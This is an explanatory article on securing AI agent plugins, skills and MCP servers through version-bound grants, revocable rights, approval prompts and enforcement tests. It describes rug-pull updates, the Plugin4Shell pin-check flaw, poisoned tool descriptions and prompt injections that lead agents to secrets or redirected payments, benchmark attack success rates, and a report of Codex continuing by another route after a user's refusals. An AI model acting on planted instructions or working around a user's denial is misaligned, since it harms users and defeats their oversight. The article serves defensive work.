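When a documentation team grants its converter a few narrow rights, it approves one version of the converter for one job. The converter's author may release a new version the next day, and the job may finish while the rights stay in force. If the supervisor records only that "the converter may read the project folder", it will apply that grant to code nobody has reviewed and to tasks the team did not have in mind.

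### An attack that waits for approval

In a rug pull, a component changes for the worse after people have come to trust it. For example, the Postmark server was a working tool that began copying outgoing mail to a hidden recipient after people had adopted it. Shen and colleagues describe a common weakness behind rug pulls, in which a registry stores only a link to a component, so the content behind the link can change after the review while users still trust the approved version.

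Attackers can publish a component themselves or take over someone else's. The security company AIR tested the first route by building a malicious skill, which spread until AIR controlled more than 26,000 agents, according to its September 2026 disclosure, *Plugin4Shell*. AIR also counted 925 skills already in use that had been hijacked, or could be, through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own counts, and it sells protection against such attacks.

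A review before installation can't stop a harmful update, because the component contains nothing harmful when it is reviewed. Suppose a document converter works properly for three months, and then its publisher releases a version that copies passwords from the project folder into the last page of each document. The new version needs no additional permissions to do this.

A component's settings can change after approval, as well as its code. Canyon Road, a vendor of agent security software, lists MCPoison, a flaw from August 2025 that the security company Check Point found. An attacker could alter an MCP configuration that the user had already approved, and the altered version would then run commands whenever the user opened the project.

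Some systems don't pin components to one version. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code's plugin updates had no version pinning and no content check, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was then on the project's default branch. AIR, by contrast, describes pinning to a reviewed version as the industry's standard answer to rug pulls. Red Hat's warning probably applies to plugins whose marketplace doesn't pin them.

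### Tying a grant to one version

A supervisor can detect a change with a hash, a short string computed from a file's content. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. A name or version number is much weaker evidence that a component is unchanged, because the author chooses it.

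A version-bound grant for the converter might look like this:

```json
{
  "component": "converter",
  "content_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "purpose": "Build the public manual",
  "rights": {
    "read": ["project/docs/public/"],
    "run": ["pandoc"],
    "contact": []
  },
  "granted_by": "docs-team",
  "ends": "when the manual is finished"
}
```

The supervisor then follows the same steps every time it loads the component:

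1. It computes the hash of the whole package, including the manifest, scripts and reference documents.
2. If a current grant lists that hash, it starts the component with its effective rights.
3. If no grant lists the hash, it treats the package as a new version, compares the new manifest with the old one and asks the user about anything extra.
4. If it can't compute the hash or read the grants, or the user doesn't answer, it refuses to start the new version.

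Tying approval to the hash makes the user's grant U, in the formula for effective rights, an empty set for every version the user hasn't approved. Without the hash, an update could gain new rights if the user had accepted everything the operator allows. For example, if the operator allows Git, an update that adds Git to its manifest would receive that right without anybody noticing.

The hash covers only what the supervisor includes in it. If that is just the SKILL.md file, an attacker can change the scripts without changing the hash. The hash also doesn't cover anything a component downloads while running. The ClawHavoc skills sent users elsewhere for the harmful program, so the attackers could have replaced that program without changing the skills. The supervisor also has to run the same copy that it hashed, from a folder that components can't write to. Otherwise, another process could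 change the files between the check and the start.

The supervisor cannot hash the code of a remote MCP server. The host can hash the server's list of tools and their descriptions, which would reveal a newly poisoned description, but the server's code can change while the descriptions stay the same. Signed claims like those that Enclawed checks don't reveal such a change either, because they cover the server rather than the code it is currently running.

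### Which updates need a new decision?

A supervisor can sort updates by comparing what the new manifest requests with what the user approved:

| Update to the converter | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the help text | Same | Review the change, or carry the grant over if the operator's policy allows it |
| Stops using the template host | Smaller | The same, and remove the unused right |
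| Adds network access | Larger | Keep running the old version and ask the user |
| Arrives with a hash that doesn't match the published one | Can't be trusted | Refuse |

The first row, where an update requests no new permissions, is the hardest to handle. If users must approve every corrected typo, they soon stop reading the dialogs. But a malicious update often needs no new permissions, as with the converter that copies passwords into the document. The scrutiny an update deserves therefore depends on the permissions the component already has. The fetcher can contact only one site and reads no private data, so the team risks little by letting it update automatically. The converter reads the project and the publisher holds a key, so somebody should review the changes in each release.

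Keeping a component at an old version also leaves its security flaws unfixed. If an honest author releases an update that fixes a flaw in the converter but also requests a new permission, the user has to either grant the permission or keep the flaw. Authors can spare users this choice by releasing security fixes separately from new features.

### SIGIL's registry

In SIGIL, every update to a skill goes through a fresh review. The registry gives each version an identifier:

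skill_id = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ time)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means the items are joined before hashing. Each version also points to the previous one, so anyone can follow a skill's history. The formula doesn't list the permission manifest as an input, although Shen and colleagues state that the identifier binds the manifest too. The registry keeps the manifest in a record that nobody can alter undetected, so the omission may not matter there. A supervisor without such a registry should hash the manifest along with the other inputs.

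In SIGIL, the old version of a skill stays available while auditors review an update. At least five auditors examine each submission with methods they choose and vote "safe", "unsafe" or "abstain". Votes count for more if the auditor's earlier votes held up. In the example settings, SIGIL admits the skill if "safe" votes make up at least 60% of the vote weight, excluding abstentions. Auditors also pay a deposit and lose part of it if they vote against the final verdict or approve a skill that later proves malicious.

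Skills reach the agent's context only through the loader. The loader fetches most skills from the registry. Some private skills stay on the developer's device and the registry stores only their hashes, so the loader recomputes the hash at every load and stops if it differs from the stored one.

### What SIGIL's tests found

Shen and colleagues altered each of 50 clean skills in five ways and used the resulting 250 skills in two tests. In the first, they treated the alterations as changes to a stored copy after approval, and the loader blocked all 250. A correct hash comparison should always detect such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the loader works.

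In the second, more informative test, the researchers submitted the altered skills as new versions, and the auditors rejected 95.1%. About 12 of the 250 skills therefore got through, though 95.1% of 250 isn't a whole number. Each of those would enter the registry with a valid hash, and the loader would accept it every time. Hashing prevents silent changes, but the user still depends on the quality of the review.

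Reviews can also reject harmless components. In a related test on 1,079 skills, six audit methods voting together wrongly rejected about 4.5% of the harmless ones. Shen and colleagues warn that they chose and labeled the skills partly from scanner results, and that a real committee could perform differently. A review by language model used 84,000 tokens per skill on average. The method that used the most tokens needed 419,000, or 2.8% of their estimate of the monthly quota on a $20 subscription. Since each update starts a new audit, reviewing a skill with weekly releases by that method would use about 12% of the quota every month.

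Loading is fast by comparison. Across 100 runs for each type of registry, the average load time ranged from 51.7 ms with immudb, a database, to 157.6 ms with the Solana blockchain. Nearly all of that time was spent on the request to the registry, since the local check took at most 0.495 ms. Availability is probably a larger practical problem, because a loader that queries the registry every time has to refuse every skill when the connection fails.

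SIGIL's guarantees assume that nobody can replace the loader and that honest auditors hold most of the voting weight. An approved version can become dangerous without changing, as attackers find new ways to exploit what it does. SIGIL penalises auditors if somebody later proves a skill malicious, but it leaves routine review of old versions to whoever governs the registry.

### Plugin4Shell

A hash recorded at review protects users only if the agent compares it with the component it installed. In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not do this. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR had working demonstrations against all four and informed the vendors in June. AIR published the flaw on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell.

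When a marketplace pins a plugin, it records the identifier of one reviewed snapshot of the code. The agents requested that snapshot but didn't check that they received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent reported the reviewed version, and that code would run with all of the user's access.

Users were exposed even if their plugin had been reviewed and pinned and came from a marketplace they trusted. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so the swap could reach an existing installation when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version.

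Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line of code that checks what has actually arrived and stops unless it matches the pin. The vendors' responses had diverged by 21 September:

| Agent | Status | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Anthropic patched it after AIR's report |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI patched it after AIR's report |
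| GitHub Copilot | No fix | GitHub replied that its own platform blocks the technique |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product and directs users to Antigravity, its newer agent |

GitHub's reply covers only part of the problem. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' response that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. A marketplace could lower the risk by listing only plugins from hosts that block the technique, but AIR says this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't help Gemini CLI users. Only the agent can make the final comparison, because only it handles the code that ends up on the user's machine.

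Help Net Security reports that Antigravity doesn't have the kind of pinning system the attack relies on. Moving to Antigravity avoids this flaw, but an agent without pinning needs another way to detect changes to a plugin. Otherwise, an attacker can change the plugin without having to bypass a safeguard.

AIR has a commercial interest too, and it mentions in its disclosure that customers of its own marketplace were unaffected. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real, but they don't confirm AIR's estimate that it left millions of agents vulnerable.

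### Rights that outlive the task

An unchanged component can also keep its access for too long. Suppose the team lets the converter read an unreleased design document to check one diagram. If that access lasts for the whole session, the converter can still open the document hours later, when a hidden instruction on a reference page leads the agent to look for it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for temporary access that remains after it is no longer needed.

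The simplest remedy is an expiry time, which SharedOS records in its grants. A time limit can be set without understanding the task, but it is always a guess. A ten-minute limit may be too short for a large conversion and too long for reading one diagram. The alternative is to end the right after a particular event, such as a step finishing.

### How PORTICO grants and withdraws a right

PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's system for coding agents, uses a written task contract that lists the agent's initial rights, further rights it may request, the events that end each right, and actions that are always forbidden. A request can only select a rule already in the contract, so the model can't create a new right by asking for it, however persuasive its reason.

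In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second file, which handles serialization (turning data into a form that programs can store or send):

| Step | What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task starts | Offers the first file, its test and the command that runs the test |
| 2 | The agent tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract never allows them |
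| 3 | The agent requests the serialization file | Grants access and issues one handle for reading and one for writing |
| 4 | The agent reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both actions |
| 5 | The tests pass | Ends the grant and removes the handles from the agent's options |
| 6 | The agent tries an old handle again | Refuses before anything happens to the file |

A handle is a token that stands for the right. PORTICO keeps the real record on its own side, tied to the task, the file, the kind of action and that particular period of access. Copying the handle's text out of the conversation therefore gains the agent nothing once the period is over. Before each action, PORTICO tests a condition that amounts to this:

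allowed = no general rule forbids it ∧ the current phase permits it ∧ (it was an initial right ∨ an open grant covers it)

In PORTICO, after a grant closes, the agent can regain the same access only through a new grant, which requires a trusted event such as a new phase of the task or a person's approval.

In the example, access ends when the tests pass, so a misled agent could presumably keep its access by leaving a test broken. Adding an expiry time would limit how long that access could last.

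### What the PORTICO experiments measured

Santos-Grueiro first compared PORTICO with a system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks and made identical decisions until the grants closed. After that, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a closed grant, and the other system allowed all ten. In a separate test of writing through expired grants, PORTICO carried out none of six forbidden writes, and the other system carried out all six. The two systems differed in the same way in six runs with a live model, which covered file writes, changes to the Git repository and network connections.

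These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws rights will accept old ones. They show that withdrawing rights needn't make the agent worse at its job, at least on small controlled tasks, but they are weak evidence of how often agents try to use expired rights outside staged tests.

The second comparison kept PORTICO's rules for carrying out actions but showed the model a much wider range of possible actions. Neither version carried out a forbidden action. Across four episodes, the system had to block 84 of the model's proposals with the wider range visible and 67 with PORTICO's narrower interface, about a fifth fewer. This reduction is useful because each blocked proposal wastes a step and tests a check that might have a gap, but four episodes are too few to show how large the reduction would usually be.

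A fixed, narrow set of rights also did worse than PORTICO in one respect, because it blocked legitimate work that crossed into a second file. PORTICO has this advantage only if someone provided for that need in the contract beforehand. Every action must also pass through PORTICO, and PORTICO needs a correct catalogue of what each tool call does, which is hard to provide for shell commands.

### What withdrawal can't undo

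Revoking a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Santos-Grueiro notes that a file's name can remain in the conversation after access ends. Its contents can remain too, and the agent can still pass them to the component's publisher unless the team starts a fresh context or limits where the text may go.

PORTICO's test setup handled requests one at a time. When several run at once, a write approved just before the grant closed may still happen just afterwards, so Santos-Grueiro requires concurrent systems to check the handle again immediately before the effect. Operating systems have a similar gap. On Linux, a program that has already opened a file can usually keep reading it after losing permission to open it, so the supervisor may have to stop the program as well as change its rights.

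Credentials need the most care because a copied key works anywhere. If the publisher has read the upload key, revoking its read access doesn't disable any copies. The team has to cancel the key at the website or, better, give the publisher a key that works for only one upload.

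## How well do people decide what to approve?

Someone must approve every grant, update and renewed right. Users of coding agents approve nearly all requests, and in tests so far people have also approved many that were dangerous or outside the task they had set.

### What each answer covers

When SkillGuard prompts a user, they can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. A session approval has the same limits as the permission entry, which the skill's author usually sets. If the entry for posting data lists no site, a session approval covers every site.

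Many agents offer a broader answer for MCP servers, "Always Allow", which covers a tool whatever its inputs. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs to search a sales folder for prices. The user, tired of prompts, always allows the search tool. The agent later uses the same tool to search the whole home folder without prompting the user.

A refusal can be unclear too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, Codex stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A user who clicks "deny" may mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and a single button doesn't record which.

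| Answer | What it covers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | One action | So many prompts that users stop reading them |
| Allow for the session, as in SkillGuard | Matching actions within the entry's limits | The author may have set loose limits |
| Always allow a tool | Every later call, with any inputs | Later calls reach things the user never considered |
| Deny | One action | The agent may get the same result another way |

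### What Android prompts showed earlier

Researchers found similar problems on phones. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that users often overlooked or misunderstood app permissions, which Android at the time listed in full at installation. Wijesekera and colleagues found in a 2015 field study that people's willingness to let an app use a resource depended on the context. Android later moved to run-time prompts, which gave users more of that context.

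Agents make the decision harder. An Android app requests a resource from a fixed list, such as the camera, but a coding agent writes new commands as it works. Salerno and colleagues point out that the user has to judge both what a command will do and whether it fits the task.

### A survey of 203 developers

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 124 were recruited through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a paid survey platform. The respondents lived in 25 countries, though nearly two thirds were in the United States. Half used agents every day. The questions covered how they reviewed code, how much autonomy they gave agents, which security incidents they knew of, and how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review.

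About 64% said they often approved at least one of the seven kinds without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

People who said they review code carefully did little better. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%). The gap could be due to chance. One kind of action is also enough to be counted, so a developer who studies every destructive command but always allows web access counts the same as one who approves everything.

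Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. But among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each request, but the survey didn't test this.

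Self-reports can't show what people looked at before they clicked, whether the actions they approved were harmful, or whether a closer look would have helped. Respondents may also understate their carelessness. Quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action. The researchers didn't ask about allowlists, which let users approve actions in advance. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded 251 responses that were completed too quickly, some of which may have been honest.

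Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different sample. In a survey after their interviews, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. About 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts cancel out the time an agent saves, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

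### Do people catch a bad request?

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Showing people commands they should refuse is a better test.

Hyrax, a website that covered the change to auto mode, reports a test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a model judges each action, blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many similar requests, would explain that fall but not the low rate at the start. Anthropic has used its own comparisons of auto mode with manual review to argue for its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

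Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, for example reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on the ten that a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

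| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Share approved when a prompt appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the participant for flagged actions | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that set its own rules did worst because its members rarely used them to decide in advance. The 35 members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Every private-data action in the scenario was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the user had requested, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong feeling of control.

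Yan couldn't determine why the third group approved more. Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts, since people who had chosen "never" no longer saw them and their refusals weren't counted. But that can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. The simulation involved no real money or data, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed when they decided on every action. Approving an unrequested action is therefore not always a mistake, but it does show that an action can go beyond the task and still look reasonable in a prompt.

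### Why authors request more than they need

Component authors have reasons to request too much besides avoiding complaints about missing rights. A manifest has to cover every task the component might do, so a converter that some people use outside their project folder may request the whole home folder. A narrow enough right may not exist, as with the BigQuery scopes. If every new right in an update requires another user decision, an author can avoid that delay by requesting everything in the first version, so tying grants to versions may encourage larger first requests.

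Operators are under similar pressure when they grant rights. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock notes that people who write policies may grant too much to avoid support tickets. The evidence about authors' own motives is mostly indirect.

Users can't easily correct an excessive request because they don't know what will break if they refuse. Some maintainers in the AgentBound study suggested marking rights as optional. This would help if the supervisor withheld optional rights until the user chose a feature that needed them. A component's author would then gain little by requesting them early.

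### What makes a request easy to judge

Many prompts show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved uninformative prompts, such as one to run `python3 setup.py`. Some reports involved both.

Salerno and colleagues found that 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, 81% were more willing when a request had a clear boundary, and about 67% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Most of these instincts are sound, but in the documentation pipeline read-only access is less safe than it looks, because the publisher can upload what the converter has read.

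Suppose the converter's script tries to contact an unknown host. Two prompts could describe the same event:

| What the user needs to know | Prompt that is hard to judge | Prompt that is easier to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which component is acting | The agent | The converter |
| What will happen | `sh convert.sh` | A connection to `files.example.net` |
| Whether it fits the job | Not stated | The converter's approved job needs no network |
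| What is at stake | Not stated | The converter has read 14 project files in this run |
| Whether the user can undo it | Not stated | No, once data has left the machine |
| How far a "yes" extends | Every later command | This connection only |

The better prompt is possible only if a sandbox stops the script when it tries to connect, because a hook receives only the command line. The supervisor should write the prompt's text from its own records, since the component's author could supply a reassuring explanation. SkillGuard's manifest entries, for instance, have optional fields for a description and a message in plain language.

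Offering narrower choices also helps. Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, which lets users choose, for example, which files the agent may attach to an email and who may receive them. In a study with 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. The lasting permissions under ConLeash all had limits, and an action outside those limits triggered a new prompt. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. These results show that people will choose limited permissions if a prompt offers them, but not that they refuse harmful requests more often.

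People approved at least 40% of the unrequested actions in Yan's study, even though the prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The prompts left users to work out whether the action was part of the original request, and stating this might help.

### Who should decide?

NVIDIA's red team wants a person to approve every instance of an action that would otherwise break the sandbox's isolation, such as a new network connection. It considers it inadequate for one approval to cover many later actions. It also warns that users become habituated to prompts, so it tries to keep them rare. Its guidance lets agents read and write in their working folder without approval, except for configuration files, and lets a company block sensitive locations in a way that no user can override. Frequent or harmless-looking requests would undermine this approach.

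Silverlock asks people to review only exceptions and adjusts rights based on a record of what agents did. An operator defines the rights for a kind of task once, and each run gets no more than those rights. If a right goes unused across many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If the same refusal keeps causing work to fail, and the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request, the system proposes adding the right. A person reviews each proposal, and approved changes apply only to future runs.

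The record needs careful reading because, as Silverlock notes, an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused right may exist for a rare emergency. A missing right blocks the current job, while an excessive one stays available until somebody removes it. Silverlock describes the design but does not test how well people review the proposals.

The record should also exclude the user's past approvals. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people make these decisions so that a system could make them automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure. A system trained on users who approve 97% of prompts could learn mainly to approve.

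Administrators can instead set limits before work starts. Wu and colleagues' data support this for teams, because differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy agents received, while the kind of work explained only 2.1%. If each developer decides alone, the same converter may have different rights on two laptops. But fixed limits block legitimate work that nobody foresaw, and they go out of date. If the documentation site moves, the old address stays on the list even if a stranger later takes it over. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

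| Approach | Usual errors |
|---|---|
| A person approves each risky action | Habituation, and approval of requests that look reasonable |
| People handle exceptions and review recorded use | Excessive rights that last until the next review, and blocked work in the meantime |
| Administrators set limits in advance | Blocked work, stale policy, and generous limits meant to avoid complaints |

A model can make routine approval decisions, as in auto mode, but auto mode looks for problems other than calls that exceed the user's approval. Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions with 1,435 tool calls through auto mode and found that it stopped 6 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. Most of the calls it missed were ordinary actions in the wrong place, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291, but the researchers labelled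 the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours ConLeash.

The documentation team could combine these approaches. An administrator would block access to login keys and agent settings, with no option to override, and would limit the publisher to the team's site. The team would grant each component its narrow rights before the first run. Nobody would need to approve Pandoc or the fetcher's downloads. The supervisor would ask a person only to approve a new host or folder and to read the finished document before it goes online. The decision to publish deserves the most attention and is the easiest to make well, because the person can see exactly what will become public.

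## How are these permission models tested, and what did the tests find?

A team that grants its converter one folder and one program can use a short script to test whether the supervisor enforces those limits, because the team knows in advance which attempts should be allowed. Measuring how much a permission model helps against attacks is harder, and the published results are mixed. AgentBound clearly stopped eight of 14 malicious servers from public collections. SkillGuard cut successful attacks planted in skills by roughly 40% to 50%, but one of three agents then finished fewer of its tasks.

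### Testing the mechanism itself

The basic test attempts every action the component has no right to perform and checks that each one is refused. The attempts should come from a small test program that the supervisor starts in the converter's place, with the converter's effective rights. If the team instead asked the agent to open a forbidden file, the model might decline, and the test would pass without checking the enforcement point.

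If a component fails to read a file or reach a host, that doesn't prove the permission system blocked it, since the file may not exist or the host may be down. Testers therefore also need to show that the same attempt succeeds with the limits off. *AgentBound* describes such a test, using a server that the researchers wrote to steal a private login key. Without the sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key.

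The team should also judge each attempt by its effects. Liu, who built the experimental runtime HCP, counts an attack as successful if protected content reaches the wrong caller or destination, or if a forbidden write happens, regardless of what the log records. A crash or timeout counts as inconclusive, not as a successful defence. For the converter's network test, the team could run its own server at a forbidden address and check that it received nothing.

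Calculating effective rights needs a different kind of test, because nobody can write out every combination of manifest, policy, grant, caller and denial by hand. A program can generate thousands of random combinations and check statements that should hold for all of them:

- Every allowed action lies within the manifest's request, the operator's policy, the user's grant and the caller's rights (E ⊆ R ∩ O ∩ U ∩ C).
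- No allowed action matches a denial (E ∩ D = ∅).
- Adding a party or a denial never allows anything new.
- With any party's record missing, the supervisor allows nothing.

A supervisor that refused everything would satisfy all four, so the program also has to check that an action goes through when every party allows it and nobody denies it. The generator should draw from a small pool of awkward names, such as `project/docs` next to `project/docs-private`, paths with two dots, and host names that end in somebody else's domain. Random names would rarely overlap, so almost every intersection would be empty and most bugs would stay hidden.

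Testers can run the same generated cases through a second program, which can be slow and simple, checking each action against each party's list in turn. Any disagreement between the two programs reveals a bug in one of them. Liu did something similar by writing a separate gateway with the same rules as HCP, and the two made the same decisions on the shared benchmarks. That agreement is little evidence that the rules themselves are right.

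The converter may read `project/docs/public/`, except `.env` files, and run Pandoc. Its test table could look like this:

| Test | Expected result | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Convert `guide.md` from the public subfolder | Works | Rights too narrow for the job |
| Read `project/docs/roadmap.md` | Refused | Supervisor ignores the user's limit |
| Read the roadmap through a link in the public subfolder | Refused | Supervisor compares paths only as text |
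| Read `.env` in the public subfolder | Refused | Supervisor skips the denial |
| Run Git | Refused | Execution right covers any program |
| Contact the template host | Refused | Operator's policy acts as a grant |
| Give Pandoc a web address as its input | Refused | Pandoc escapes the converter's limits |
| Start with half of the manifest missing | Doesn't start | Unreadable manifest counts as no limit |
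| Start with the list of denials deleted | Doesn't start | Missing list counts as an empty one |
| Change one character of the script after approval | Waits for a new grant | Grant depends only on the name |

### A policy file that silently does nothing

The rows about damaged files deserve the most care because a broken policy can look like a working one. GitHub lets companies control its Copilot coding agents with a file named `managed-settings.json`. On 25 September 2026, it released a validator for these settings. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A missing bracket could therefore let agents read login keys even though the file forbids it.

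Copilot handles some configuration mistakes safely. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, as of 24 November 2026, one setting stops users from switching off approval prompts altogether. If the settings file gives that setting a value that Copilot's command-line agent doesn't recognise, the agent logs the problem and keeps the prompts on. But if the file has no list of permitted MCP servers, Copilot permits every server that no rule denies. If Copilot ignores misspelled settings, an administrator who mistypes the list's name would permit all of those servers.

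GitHub combines rules from several sources much as the formula for effective rights does. A denial from any source overrides any approval, and an operation runs without a prompt only if it is on every allow list. In GitHub, a source without an allow list sets no limit, while the formula treats a missing limit as an empty set. If the security team's list failed to load, a command would need to be on only the remaining list to run without a prompt.

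Administrators can close some of these gaps with a setting that makes Copilot download fresh rules at startup. If the download fails, the command-line agent restricts the affected operations instead of using an old copy, and VS Code blocks Copilot's features. For the setting to work the first time, administrators have to deliver it through device management or a local file, because an agent can't apply a setting it hasn't downloaded yet. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that when administrators distribute the file themselves, machines that don't receive it have no such limits.

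A validator checks the file, but only an attempted violation shows whether an agent has loaded it. Convective advises opening a fresh session after every change, checking the rules the agent reports, and then trying to read a denied folder and reach a blocked site. It recommends scripting these attempts, because a tool update can silently stop a rule from applying. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) says Copilot fetches the file at sign-in and refreshes it hourly, so a test run right after a change may check the old rules.

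To test a supervisor, the team can cut the manifest or the policy short, delete it, make it unreadable, put a number where a list belongs, or misspell the name of a setting. The misspelling is probably the most revealing test, because the file remains valid JSON and many programs skip names they don't know.

### AgentBound against 14 malicious servers

The researchers behind AgentBound tested its sandbox, AgentBox, on four servers from a public set of malicious MCP servers and on ten from a public security challenge. The challenge servers appear here by number:

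| Server | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Contacts another machine instead of Google | Blocked |
| Time | Description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Not blocked |
| Weather | Changes the host it contacts | Blocked |
| WeChat | Lets an attacker slip commands into database queries | Not blocked |
| Challenge 1 | Prompt injection aimed only at the model | Not blocked |
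| Challenge 2 | Tool description leads the agent to confidential company data | Blocked |
| Challenge 3 | Prompt injection that reaches for system resources | Blocked |
| Challenge 4 | Description changes after the third call and sends the agent after API keys | Blocked |
| Challenge 5 | Poisoned tool description that reaches for system resources | Blocked |
| Challenge 6 | Prompt injection aimed only at the model | Not blocked |
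| Challenge 7 | Flaw in the server's code that needs no system resources | Not blocked |
| Challenges 8 and 9 | Attacks on the server's code that need file or shell access | Blocked |
| Challenge 10 | Several of these attacks combined | Depends on the attack |

In total, eight servers are blocked, five are not, and the result for one depends on the route. *AgentBound* counts nine preventable attacks, presumably by including the tenth challenge.

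The attacks that passed needed only permissions the server already had. The WeChat server has to query its database to do its job. An attacker who inserts a command into a query (SQL injection) changes what the query does, but the sandbox checks only the connection, which is permitted. The redirected payment also goes through a tool the agent is allowed to use.

In Challenge 4, the server was harmless at first and its description changed later. The new description could change what the agent attempted, but not which files the server could open. A permission model can therefore contain some rug pulls that a review before installation would miss.

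The researchers set out to stop only attacks that access files, networks or other system resources, so it isn't surprising that the attacks they stopped were of this kind. They wrote the manifests by hand or checked them, and one tester approved the runtime permissions. That tester presumably named the right folder and host each time, which real users may not do. The researchers didn't measure whether agents could still finish ordinary tasks in the sandbox. They also describe no attack during installation, when AgentBox's network is still open.

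### SkillGuard with three real agents

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with agents doing real work, so their results include how often a model follows a planted instruction. They took 50 test cases from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing an attack. Each attack came in two forms. The contextual form looked like a natural step in the work, such as the fake backup in the Word skill, while the obvious form stated the same goal bluntly. Each agent ran every case with and without SkillGuard. Another language model then read the transcript, files and command history to judge whether the attack had succeeded and whether the agent had completed the user's task.

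The arrows in the table run from the result without SkillGuard to the result with it:

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 mini | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
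| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard helped every agent, but Gemini CLI still carried out more than half of the contextual attacks. Claude Code followed few attacks even without SkillGuard. Pan and colleagues say this is partly because it often refuses or asks, and partly because it struggles with long tasks, which may also keep it from completing an attack.

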